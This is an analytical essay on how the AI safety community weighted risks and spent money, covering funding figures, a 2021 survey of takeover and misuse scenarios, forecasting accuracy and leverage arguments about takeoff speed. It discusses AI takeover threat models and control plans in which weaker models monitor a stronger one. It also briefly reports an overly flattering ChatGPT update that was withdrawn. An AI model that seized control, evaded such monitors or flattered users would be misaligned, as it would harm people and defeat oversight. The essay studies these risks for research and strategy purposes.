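Farquhar's breakdown has no category for misuse or for compute. The two projects whose titles come closest to misuse, on AI threats to the financial system and on the security of machine-learning systems, together spent about $110,000 in 2016, less than 2% of the total. This is partly because Farquhar left out near-term AI policy and ordinary computer security research, where most work on misuse would have been. The Future of Humanity Institute's general budget probably also covered some early work on malicious use.

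Technical work also had an advantage with donors because it was easier to judge. The *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a guide for donors, assessed organisations almost entirely on their papers, partly because papers are much easier to measure than outreach. The other reason was a belief that progress had to come from persuading AI researchers, which "popular/political work" would not do. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes a similar difficulty in modelling mathematically how funding turns into progress. Strategy research might be vital, but its effects were hard to quantify.

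### The largest funder and policy

In late 2020 Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, listed the funder's grants for AI governance in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. There were 37, and he estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance. Of those 22, Open Philanthropy made seven between 2016 and 2018, one in 2019 and 14 in 2020. (The only one in 2016 was for Robin Hanson's work at George Mason University.)

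Governance received few grants until 2020, but the count understates its funding. The only governance grant in 2019 was $55 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That came to $11 million a year, slightly more than Farquhar's forecast for the whole field's spending in 2017.

Muehlhauser also explained why Open Philanthropy didn't fund more. It often could not tell whether a policy would do good or harm. For example, stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or they might push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. He called this "sign uncertainty" and gave two imaginary grants of $1 million:

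- The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units.
- The second has the same 40% chance of success and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units.

The second grant is half as valuable, although it is twice as likely to help as to harm. A funder could reason this way while fully expecting governments to get involved, so Open Philanthropy's low spending on policy is weak evidence that it expected governments to stay out.

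Budgets can also understate the importance of work done out of public view. Posting as lukeprog, Muehlhauser later wrote that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, arguably including the export controls on chips, came from dozens of people "toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He had a stake in this view, since he had made many of the grants himself. But a few well-placed officials can matter a great deal while adding very little to total spending.

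### Staff and money since 2022

Later counts show a large move towards policy. In 2022, an estimated 300 people did technical work at AI safety organisations and 100 did everything else. By September 2025, the same method gave 620 and 489, so the non-technical share had risen from 25% to 44%. Part of the rise came from government hiring, as 85 of the 489 worked at bodies that Britain, the European Union and the United States had set up since 2022. Excluding all staff at those bodies, technical and non-technical, the share would still be about 41%.

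Technical research also moved away from agent foundations, the mathematics of idealised agents, which had received all technical funding in 2014. In the 2025 count, only eight people, about 1% of technical staff, were at active organisations devoted to it.

The count is rough. It misses many university researchers and several Chinese groups. Its list of policy staff includes people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind but nobody from Anthropic. The list also includes 25 people at a Cambridge research centre where, according to one member, perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. The count has no category for misuse. The closest is AI security, with 21 people, but staff who test models for dangerous abilities mostly appear under other headings.

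Biosecurity grants are only a partial proxy for spending on misuse, because they include work unrelated to AI, and some AI safety money pays for security work that also prevents misuse. Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by September. Biosecurity grants more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but their share of its combined spending on biosecurity and technical AI safety hardly changed, from about 15% to 16%. This is some evidence against the complaint that misuse took resources from misalignment. In 2026 the funder also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, about as much as its biosecurity grants up to September.

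Nobody outside the funders can work out what share of 2026 AI safety funding went to misuse. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists spending by funder but not by type of work. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, names misuse as one of its three concerns within AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation focuses partly on defences against biological and cyber attacks, but by November it had not listed the grants, worth $130 million or more, that it was finalising in June. Even Coefficient Giving's public database leaves out the grant to Resolution.

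### The survey of 2021

Spending shows only what people paid for. For what they thought was likely, the best source is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied (56%). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of these was to be the explanation:

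- A single hostile AI quickly becomes able to take over the world, as in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- Many AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people gradually lose influence over the future.
- People fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without AI.
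- People deliberately misuse AI outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The averages were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else". Respondents disagreed a lot. For the first scenario, a quarter of them gave 5% or less and a quarter gave 20% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

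By 2020, the sudden takeover that had dominated early writing was only one worry among several. Since entering the field, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for it. They may have come to expect some other catastrophe first, without thinking fast takeoff any less plausible. The median estimate for all three kinds of misaligned AI together was still 50%.

Scott Alexander, who saw the unpublished full results, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that the median chance of any AI catastrophe was about 10%. Multiplying the medians gives very roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI (0.1 × 0.5) and a 1% chance from misuse (0.1 × 0.1). People in government and policy work worried somewhat more about war and misuse than technical researchers did (perhaps 15% compared with 10%, figures Alexander read from graphs).

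### Comparing the probabilities with the spending

If spending had followed these probabilities, misuse would have received about a sixth of it. In 2016, projects resembling misuse work received less than 2%. However, the two figures are four years apart, and researchers may have become more worried about misuse in between. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of 2020 spending by scenario.

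Clarke and colleagues made a comparison that avoids this problem. They observed that the sudden-takeover scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents thought it no more likely. Nearly all the others had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. This is good evidence that war and misuse got less attention relative to their probability than sudden takeover did. It doesn't show that this was a mistake, because work on sudden takeover might have achieved more per unit of effort.

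The survey is a poor guide to milder harms. A respondent who was sure that criminals would use AI for fraud and hacking, but thought this would never threaten humanity's future, would have given misuse a very low number. Clarke and colleagues also did not ask how likely governments were to regulate AI or restrict chips.

Their definition of catastrophe also caused some confusion. It included any disaster that people could have avoided by handling AI differently, even a nuclear war that a safe AI would have prevented if somebody had built one. At least one respondent remembered being unsure whether to include such cases. The scenarios also overlapped in places, and Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results cautiously.

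### Seventeen interviews about mistakes

In 2024 Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts whether the community had made or was making any big mistakes. Nine criticised its reliance on theoretical arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Eight thought it was too insular. Three said it had underestimated what it could achieve through the public and governments.

McLean asked an open question, so each number counts only the people who thought of a subject and considered it important enough to raise. The 14 who didn't mention policy may also have thought the community had neglected it. McLean also did not choose the 17 at random, and a question about mistakes naturally invites complaints. The answers therefore don't show that about half the community thought it relied too much on theory, or that fewer than a fifth thought it had neglected policy.

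Even a random sample of 17 people would give only a rough estimate of how common a view is in the whole community. If three of them held the view, the share of the community holding it could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. If nine did, the range would be about 28% to 77%.

The explanations people gave for the neglect of policy are more useful than the counts. Jamie Bernardi attributed it partly to mistrust of governments and doubt that people could solve problems together. Holly Elmore suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. One reader of the interviews thought the early focus on technical work might have been sensible anyway, because the community's first members were so bad at politics that they would probably have failed at it or made things worse.

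Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical research, arguing that there were no capable general models to experiment on. The same reader replied that some experiments could have started sooner. Researchers eventually learned a good deal by finding ways to beat strong Go programs, and they could have begun soon after a free one, Leela Zero, came out in 2017. This seems right for a few projects, though Go programs could not have taught anyone much about systems that follow instructions in ordinary language.

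### Forecasts about language models

Recollections like these are open to hindsight bias. Dated forecasts are not, and they allow a comparison between the safety community and everyone else.

AI Impacts, a research group that began as a MIRI project, helped survey machine-learning researchers in 2016. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update July 2017* (2017). Ajeya Cotra, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper later checked the survey's shorter-term forecasts on their blog, Planned Obsolescence. They found these forecasts reasonably accurate overall, but too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language and programming.

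AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, and the forecasts were less accurate than before. Researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also did badly. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013, ran a forecasting contest on two benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

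| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters thought a MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely. Steinhardt, a researcher from the safety community, had expected even slower progress, so his error was larger. He did much better the next year. The actual results for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, both close to the middle of what he expected.

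### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. They made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. On the four AI questions it describes, these were the probabilities people had given to what actually happened:

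| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better but were still surprised. Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general.

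Both groups also forecast far too little spending. They predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, and a run of that size takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilization. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $140 million, so developers had probably reached the range forecast for 2030 five years early. Cotra wrote in 2023 that a run would probably cost over $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who believed the tournament's forecasts had little reason to expect a few very large buyers of chips.

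The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy correlated with their views about humanity's long-term survival, and found correlations that were all close to zero. Good forecasts about benchmarks therefore don't show whose views on catastrophe deserve more trust.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was nearly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved), and for a test of AI research tasks. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The charge that the community underweighted misuse is most convincing for hacking, but at least on this test, other forecasters also underestimated AI's progress.

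The most recent scoring covers 18 months of forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever those leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

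Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which has long encouraged people to work on AI safety, also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. He was right that the main drivers of progress would keep working, but he underestimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued.

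Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and he has an interest in showing that worries about rapid progress were reasonable. Epoch AI's results also suggest that "almost everyone" is slightly overstated, at least for benchmarks in 2025. But as in 2021 and 2022, superforecasters generally underestimated progress, and people who followed AI closely made smaller errors.

### Whether the safety community did worse than others

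There is little sign that the AI safety field underweighted fast AI progress. In 2021 Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The tournament's superforecasters gave only 2.3%, despite having up to a year's more evidence. Steinhardt is a clear counterexample, but his later forecasts were better, and he believed his first ones had still been less wrong than most of his colleagues' would have been.

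The AI safety community's forecasting record is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems. People often join the community because they expect powerful AI soon, so their forecasts will look good whenever AI advances quickly, whether or not their reasoning is sound. If progress had stalled in 2022, the superforecasters would have looked right. The named forecasters are also few and unrepresentative, since most people in the community never published a numerical forecast.

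Forecasts of how fast AI will progress also give little indication of what form it will take. Yudkowsky gave the higher probability to AI winning Olympiad gold, but he had expected powerful AI to come from a new architecture. A researcher who correctly expects very capable AI soon can therefore still spend ten years on mathematics that doesn't apply to it.

There are almost no forecasts about chips or government action to compare with outcomes. None of these contests scored forecasts about export controls or about governments delaying a model's release, and Barnett's 2023 forecasts of regulation are mostly undated or unresolved. On misuse, the people who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial expected too much of AI, whereas the benchmark forecasters expected too little.

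## What leverage reasoning contributed

People can give a scenario little weight without thinking about leverage, because they don't expect it to happen, lack the skills to prepare for it, or have never thought of it. Good evidence of leverage reasoning would be a dated argument in which somebody accepts that a scenario is likely but recommends preparing for another because work would achieve more there. Without one, a critic can only reconstruct the reasoning, which shows that leverage could have led people to their choice but not that it did.

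### Takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord explicitly applied leverage reasoning to takeoff. They advised aiming technical research at fast takeoff because little other work would happen in that scenario. This advice applies even to someone who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely.

But their essay came out in August 2014, more than a year after MIRI had made mathematics its main focus, so it can't have caused that decision. Yudkowsky had been defending fast takeoff since at least 2008, and someone who expects a fast takeoff doesn't need a leverage argument to prepare for one. MIRI's original plan, to build a safe AI itself, also depended on expecting a fast takeoff. In a video from 2011 or earlier, quoted in a comment on Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Yudkowsky explains the plan: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." This is partly an argument from neglectedness,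 since he thought nobody else would do the job. But the plan made sense only if a small nonprofit could plausibly build the first powerful AI.

The leverage argument mattered more for people who doubted Yudkowsky's forecast, because it gave them a reason to support the same research anyway. It also made their priorities very hard to change.

### How a large ratio drowns out evidence

Suppose people divide their work between fast and slow takeoff in proportion to probability times leverage. If fast takeoff has probability p, and a unit of work does R times as much good there as in a slow takeoff, then

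fast takeoff's share = pR ÷ (pR + 1 − p)

Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff might bring hundreds of times as much safety work, so R could be 100. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 50% chance should then spend 50 ÷ 50.5, or 99%, of their effort on it. If Hanson persuades them that the chance is only 10%, the share falls to 10 ÷ 10.9, or 92%, so changing their mind about the central question in the debate moves only about 7% of their work.

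With smaller ratios, the forecast matters much more:

| Leverage ratio (R) | Share if p = 50% | Share if p = 10% | Share if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 10 | 91% | 53% | 9% |
| 30 | 97% | 77% | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% | 50% |

At a ratio of 3, the same change of mind cuts fast takeoff's share of the work from three-quarters to one-quarter. At a ratio of 10, it still frees more than a third of all the work for something else. Better forecasts would therefore have changed priorities a lot if the true ratio was between about 3 and 10, but hardly at all if it was 100.

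The two scenarios get equal shares when p = 1 ÷ (1 + R), which is 25% for a ratio of 3, 9% for 10, and 1% for 100. Probably no one can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event with no precedent, so at a ratio of 100 almost no realistic forecast would have given people a reason to do mainly something else.

If work really does a hundred times as much good in one scenario, people should keep doing it through a good deal of contrary evidence. But an error in that ratio matters as much as an equally large error in the odds, and the ratio got much less scrutiny. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the likelihood of a fast takeoff for months in 2008 and returned to it for years, while the "hundreds of times" figure was a guess in a short essay.

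People's later choices suggest that most of them weren't using a ratio like that. Agent foundations received all the field's technical funding in 2014 but had only about 1% of technical staff at active organisations by 2025. If that work represented all preparation for fast takeoff, and the ratio had stayed at 100, so small a share would have made sense only if the probability of fast takeoff had fallen to about 0.01%, and hardly anyone was that confident it wouldn't happen. The comparison is crude, since experiments on language models may also help in a fast takeoff, and much of the change came from new people joining. Still, priorities changed roughly as one would expect if people had been following their beliefs about what kind of AI was coming.

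### Compute

Compute seems to have received little weight because of the scenario people had in mind. In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that a brain emulation project would be fairly easy to monitor because it needed a lot of physical equipment, whereas AI research required only a personal computer. He thought a lone hacker might build the first superintelligence. On those assumptions, there was little reason to study chip factories.

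The idea of limiting hardware did come up in Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. One participant expected that whenever somebody invented a new AI technique, the world would already have many times the hardware needed to run it. They suggested that an international agreement, reached in advance, might restrict advanced AI to a limited amount of hardware for a time. But the proposal depended on theoretical results that nobody had yet.

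Some researchers still hold the older view. In the discussion of Dai's 2025 post, one commenter wrote that superintelligence "doesn't require much compute, just ideas".

Leverage reasoning may have contributed indirectly. Suppose someone in 2014 thought there was a 50% chance that the decisive project would need thousands of chips, and that controlling chips would be worth 10 units in that case and nothing otherwise. Controlling chips would then have an expected value of 5 units, but someone who planned only for a project in a basement would have counted it as zero. This account is a reconstruction, and a simpler explanation for the years before 2018 is that people sincerely believed the decisive project would fit in a basement. That belief was harder to hold after "AI and Compute" appeared, and the shortage of people who knew anything about chips probably mattered more.

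### Governments

Bostrom also made an explicit leverage argument about governments. He expected a state to try to nationalise any project on its territory that it thought was close to takeoff, although he couldn't rule out that intelligence agencies would miss the signs completely. He argued that private individuals could achieve the most if powerful states stayed fairly oblivious. Activists might therefore want to plan mostly for that scenario, even if they thought it more likely that states would "end up calling all the shots".

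Suppose there is a 70% chance that states take charge and a 30% chance that they notice too late. If an activist's work is worth 1 unit in the first case and 5 in the second, the expected values are 0.7 and 1.5, so the activist should prepare for the less likely scenario. Someone who followed this advice could have predicted the events of 2023 to 2026 and still not have prepared for them.

The Center on Long-Term Risk warned that people who act as if governments will get involved late should not start believing it. If a community plans mostly for a world where officials aren't paying attention, newcomers who read those plans may mistake the assumption for a forecast.

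It is hard to tell how many people followed Bostrom's advice. Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay uses psychology to forecast that people won't react in time, an argument that doesn't depend on leverage. Open Philanthropy made few policy grants because a policy might do harm. In the comments on Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), one reader blamed the neglect of government responses on the assumption of a very fast takeoff. If takeoff comes with no warning, "what governments do doesn't matter", and there's little point in predicting it. This is a leverage argument about governments, but beliefs and fears about policy explain more of what people did.

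### Misuse

Misuse is the least documented case. In 2015, Scott Alexander argued that hardly anyone would be able to control a superintelligence, so there would be few chances to misuse one. That is a claim about probability, whereas an argument from leverage would be that banks, police forces and security companies already fight crime, so a few AI safety researchers could add little.

The closest early statement of this reasoning is about AI policy in general. In its 2014 essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk saw value in thinking about AI policy well ahead of time, but didn't consider the benefit astronomical, partly because "society will pick up the slack" as the subject became more prominent. Applying this argument to misuse is a plausible reconstruction. The argument would have been roughly right for fraud and propaganda, but wrong for hacking with language models, which AI companies are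 better placed to notice than security firms are.

### Estimating leverage from inside one scenario

The 100-to-1 ratio comes from imagining a fast takeoff and noticing how few people would be working on safety. But the work also has to reach the right system, and the problem has to be solvable.

Vinding's *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* discusses a similar argument, that people should concentrate on scenarios where one AI system gains power because influencing that system would affect everything. He objects that people may have to identify the system in advance and could easily choose the wrong one. If ten projects look equally likely to build it and a researcher can influence only one, the leverage falls by a factor of ten. A leverage ratio of 100 then becomes 10, and a person who gives fast takeoff a 10% chance should spend 53% of their effort on it instead of 92%.

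Difficulty can reduce the ratio just as much. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their conclusion depended on how likely people were to succeed in each kind of takeoff. The reply was that it did, but probably only modestly, because no existing argument about difficulty was very reliable. Others have argued that a fast takeoff would be hopeless, so work should go to scenarios where people have a better chance. If there is a 90% chance that no work done beforehand could make a fast takeoff safe, the leverage falls by another factor of ten. The ratio is then 1, and fast takeoff gets 10% of the work, the same as its probability.

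The estimate for slow takeoff would need similar deductions, and any that apply equally to both scenarios cancel out. But they probably don't apply equally, because during a slow takeoff people can watch which companies are ahead and try out safety methods before the most dangerous systems exist. Estimating both scenarios with the same care would probably have given a ratio well below 100, though nobody can say how far.

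Treating neglectedness as a property of a whole scenario also hid differences between the problems within it. The amount of AI safety work could grow hundreds of times over, and nearly all of it could go to stopping chatbots from insulting customers, leaving some other problem untouched. Compute governance, for example, was still a tiny subject in 2021, when AI safety as a whole had grown a lot. Anyone who thought a slow takeoff likely should have asked which problems would stay neglected within it.

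### Assuming help from others

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that who does alignment research depends on the speed of AI takeoff. On his account, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious in a fast takeoff than it was in 2022, so people who worry about catastrophe will do most of the research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems first appear in commercial systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies put a lot of work into solving them.

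What a safety researcher should do depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff is fast, the job is much like ordinary science, where people try to solve a technical problem because somebody has to. If takeoff is slow, today's researchers are in what Shlegeris called "a weird collaboration across time" with a much larger group of AI developers who will work on alignment later. Today's researchers then have to guess which parts of the problem those developers will neglect, and work on those parts.

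Shlegeris's own examples were ideas that researchers, including Christiano, had proposed for supervising advanced AI. One was to use existing models to help people judge a new model's answers, and another was to have models argue against each other. He had come to think that developers would obviously try simple versions of both, so he saw the early proposals more as attempts to work out how far such methods could go than as inventions. He still wasn't sure that companies would push the methods to their limits.

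His argument is more careful than the one from 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord used the expected help as a reason to give slow takeoff less technical work, while Shlegeris used it as a reason to choose the work differently. But his version also depends on a forecast of what other people will do, and several researchers challenged it:

- One argued that companies have an incentive to remove problems that customers can see, which may produce systems whose remaining problems nobody can see. A large amount of commercial work could then leave the danger hidden.
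- Another imagined a developer giving a self-driving car 1,001 separate fixes. The car would behave well most of the time, but the fixes would teach nobody how to make a more general AI safe.
- A third pointed out that some research takes years however many people join in. If safety research takes one year longer than takeoff does, an early start matters even when takeoff is slow.
- A fourth thought that most alignment research already came from people who weren't motivated by catastrophic risk, and that the safety community had been too dismissive of methods that seemed crude.

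The overly agreeable 2025 update to ChatGPT gives some support to both Shlegeris and the first critic. OpenAI withdrew it because users could see what was wrong, but a model that flattered people more subtly might have stayed in use.

The 2014 guess about how much help would come later has held up surprisingly well. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2025, about 200 times the $1.75 million that Farquhar counted for the whole field in 2014. However, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had imagined society as a whole becoming concerned, as it did about climate change, whereas Coefficient Giving is the safety community's own main funder. A good part of the later help came from people whom the community had persuaded, trained or paid, so that part depended on what early researchers did, and a slow takeoff alone would not have brought it. If those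 researchers had all worked on mathematics for a sudden leap, there would have been less help.

Even after years of growth in the field, people still disagree about how much companies would have done on their own. In the comments on *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant doubts that the safety community made much difference to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because companies had a market incentive to do that research anyway. In 2014, people had even less evidence about what companies would do on their own.

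### What people learn from studying likely futures

The Center on Long-Term Risk had raised another objection in 2014. It argued that people who study the most likely future also learn about international relations, institutions and other technologies, which puts them in a better position to find new ways to help than people who study an unlikely future and learn less that applies to the real one. In the words of its essay, "Edifices of understanding are not built on Pascalian wagers", meaning bets on a very small chance of a very large benefit.

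The essay also argues that improving one's probabilities usually matters more than refining estimates of how good or bad each outcome would be. For example, medieval philosophers would have done better to investigate whether God existed than to work out in great detail which acts of worship would bring the greatest reward.

Multiplying probability by leverage misses these benefits if leverage includes only the direct effect of a unit of work. Suppose a team has ten years and produces one unit of work a year on theory about a fast takeoff, for a total of 10 units. If it instead spends the first year experimenting with existing AI systems, which produces nothing useful in itself but makes each later year 20% more productive, the total is 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 units. Any improvement above about 11% makes up for the lost year, unless the takeoff comes before the team can use what it learned.

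Something similar happened with compute. Amodei, one of MIRI's sceptical visitors in 2013, helped write "AI and Compute" in 2018. He learned how fast training runs were growing by working where people ran them. The finding was useful for forecasting, safety research and government policy, and nobody could have derived it from a theory of ideal agents.

The benefit also runs the other way to some extent, since people who train on one scenario can later work on another. Several of MIRI's early collaborators, including Christiano, went on to work on language models. But skills in mathematical logic carry over less well than experience with real systems. One early contributor to MIRI-style theory, commenting on *What just happened a retrospective of AI alignment*, says the theory has little connection to aligning the AI that companies are now building and calls it "only" an extremely fun field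 of mathematics and philosophy.

### Other causes

Leverage reasoning is one of several competing explanations for the low weight people gave gradual progress, compute, government action and misuse. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each one contributed.

| Cause | Gradual progress | Compute | Government action | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage reasoning | Some | Indirect at most | Some | Little |
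| Sincere belief in fast takeoff | Large | Large | Large | Some |
| Distrust of government | Little | Some | Large | Little |
| Founders' skills and tastes | Some | Some | Large | Some |
| Fear of starting a race | Little | Little | Some | Little |
| No capable models to study | Some | Little | None | Some |

Belief in fast takeoff explains the most about these priorities because many other choices depended on it. It made chips seem irrelevant, governments too slow, and criminal use of chatbots minor compared with an AI that nobody could control.

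Distrust of government is harder to assess. The same reader of Barnett's essay who blamed fast takeoff described the community around San Francisco as "techno-optimistic libertarians" who assumed that governments would do nothing useful. Barnett replied that he shared many of those biases but had drawn the opposite conclusion, because a libertarian should expect governments to regulate any frightening new technology, probably badly. He has a point, since distrust explains why people didn't want to rely on officials but not why they expected officials to do nothing.

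Another commenter suggested how that expectation might have arisen. By 2021, some researchers found it obvious that AI would transform the world within a couple of decades, and they saw governments doing almost nothing. They concluded that governments were incapable of responding, when many officials simply hadn't seen or understood the evidence. Once politicians had used ChatGPT and heard from famous scientists, they reacted fairly quickly.

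The founders' skills also affected their choices. They were mostly good at mathematics, programming and philosophy, so it was reasonable for them to leave politics to others. When MIRI turned to mathematics in 2013, it also decided to put less effort into public outreach. Choosing work based on what a particular person can do well resembles leverage reasoning, but it is a poor guide for a whole community, which can recruit people with other skills.

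Some people also kept quiet because they feared that attention would speed up AI development. In 2014, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed this among the arguments against wider publicity, along with the chance that a frightened public would demand harmful measures. It also listed arguments for publicity, including that public pressure might restrain an arms race. A commenter on the retrospective thinks that drawing attention to powerful AI will inevitably lead some people to race towards it. That fear was reasonable, given that Musk helped found OpenAI because he worried about AI. But it was a concern about doing harm, and would have applied even if leverage had been the same in every scenario.

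The lack of capable models is a good excuse for the small amount of experimental work before about 2020, but not for neglecting chips and governments, which people could have studied without any AI.

### Would early policy work have failed?

The best-known defence of the early technical focus is that its founders would have been bad at anything else. A reader of McLean's interviews made this argument, fearing more events like a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which they blamed for OpenAI's founding. On this view, policy work made sense only once the community began to attract people who were good at it.

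In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo discussed whether to campaign for a pause in AI development and counted the focus on technical alignment as "one really good thing" about the movement until recently. A participant in the retrospective's comments credits MIRI with a plan that "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand how intelligent agents work before spending a lot of money and compute on systems that nobody understood. When MIRI didn't get past that step, the world was not much worse off. A failed campaign, by contrast, can discredit a cause or produce a bad law that lasts for decades.

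Dai disagrees that the plan was so harmless. If the theory had seemed to work, a small and secretive team would have gone on to build a self-improving AI with no outsiders to check for mistakes. He thinks it was lucky that MIRI's ideas fell so far short that the plan failed early.

Some evidence also suggests that the community's institutes could earn policymakers' trust. Another commenter on Barnett's essay cites a ranking of think tanks that placed the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute above Chatham House, a famous British foreign policy institute, for work on AI. The ranking drew on a large survey of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers. A second commenter warned against relying on it much, but it does make it harder to believe that these people were hopeless at policy.

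More importantly, the defence applies to individual researchers but not to funders. A mathematician who would do badly in a government ministry should not work in one. A donor can pay someone else to do the work, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology under Jason Matheny, a former head of the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Earlier donors had much less money, but they could have looked for such a person too.

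### The case for cheap policy work

Sound leverage reasoning could have favoured some of this work from the start. By Farquhar's figures, about $4.7 million went to technical research in 2016 and $1.5 million to strategy and policy. If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed in his model, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. An extra dollar would then have done more good in strategy and policy if that area was at least a third as important as technical research. For the small international relations team at Yale, which spent perhaps $20,000, the threshold would have been less than half a percent. The formula exaggerates the value of the first few dollars in any area, so the Yale threshold is unreliable. But even the one-third threshold would have justified more policy work for anyone who thought governments had a moderate chance of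 mattering.

Bostrom's full argument also supports starting policy work while officials are still ignoring the subject. He thought private individuals had the greatest opportunities when states were oblivious, or when early activists could strongly affect whether, when and with what attitude states became involved. In the second case, a few well-prepared people may shape what governments do for years. Government attention makes that earlier influence more valuable, even though it reduces the value of an extra activist later.

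Bostrom acted on this himself by starting a paper in 2016, with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, on how governments should approach superintelligence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) sets out what would be unusual about the problem and which considerations policymakers should therefore give extra weight. Work of this kind needs only a few salaries and almost no computing power. It would also be useful in a fast takeoff, when officials would have no time to write a plan and would have to use an existing one.

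The usual worry that policy might do harm is much weaker for work like this. A premature law can be hard to repeal, but studying chip supply chains or training a few dozen people for government jobs commits nobody to a law. In McLean's interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), governance was among the research directions that most excited AI safety experts. A handful of people working on it ten years earlier could have learned the subject when mistakes would have done less harm.

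## Leverage estimates from 2023 to 2026

People now face a choice about timelines similar to the one they once faced about takeoff. Someone who thinks AI could automate all AI research by 2028, but probably won't until later, has to decide how much to prepare for the early date. That still depends on probability times leverage, and people still estimate leverage largely by guessing how much others will help.

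### Early or late

If powerful AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them matters more. The risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is probably also higher, which leaves more risk to remove. Forethought expects an early takeoff to be faster. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI use weaker, trusted models to monitor and help train it, and these plans work less well if abilities rise quickly. However, today's models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values, so an AI built soon with the same methods may be easier to align than a later one of a different kind.

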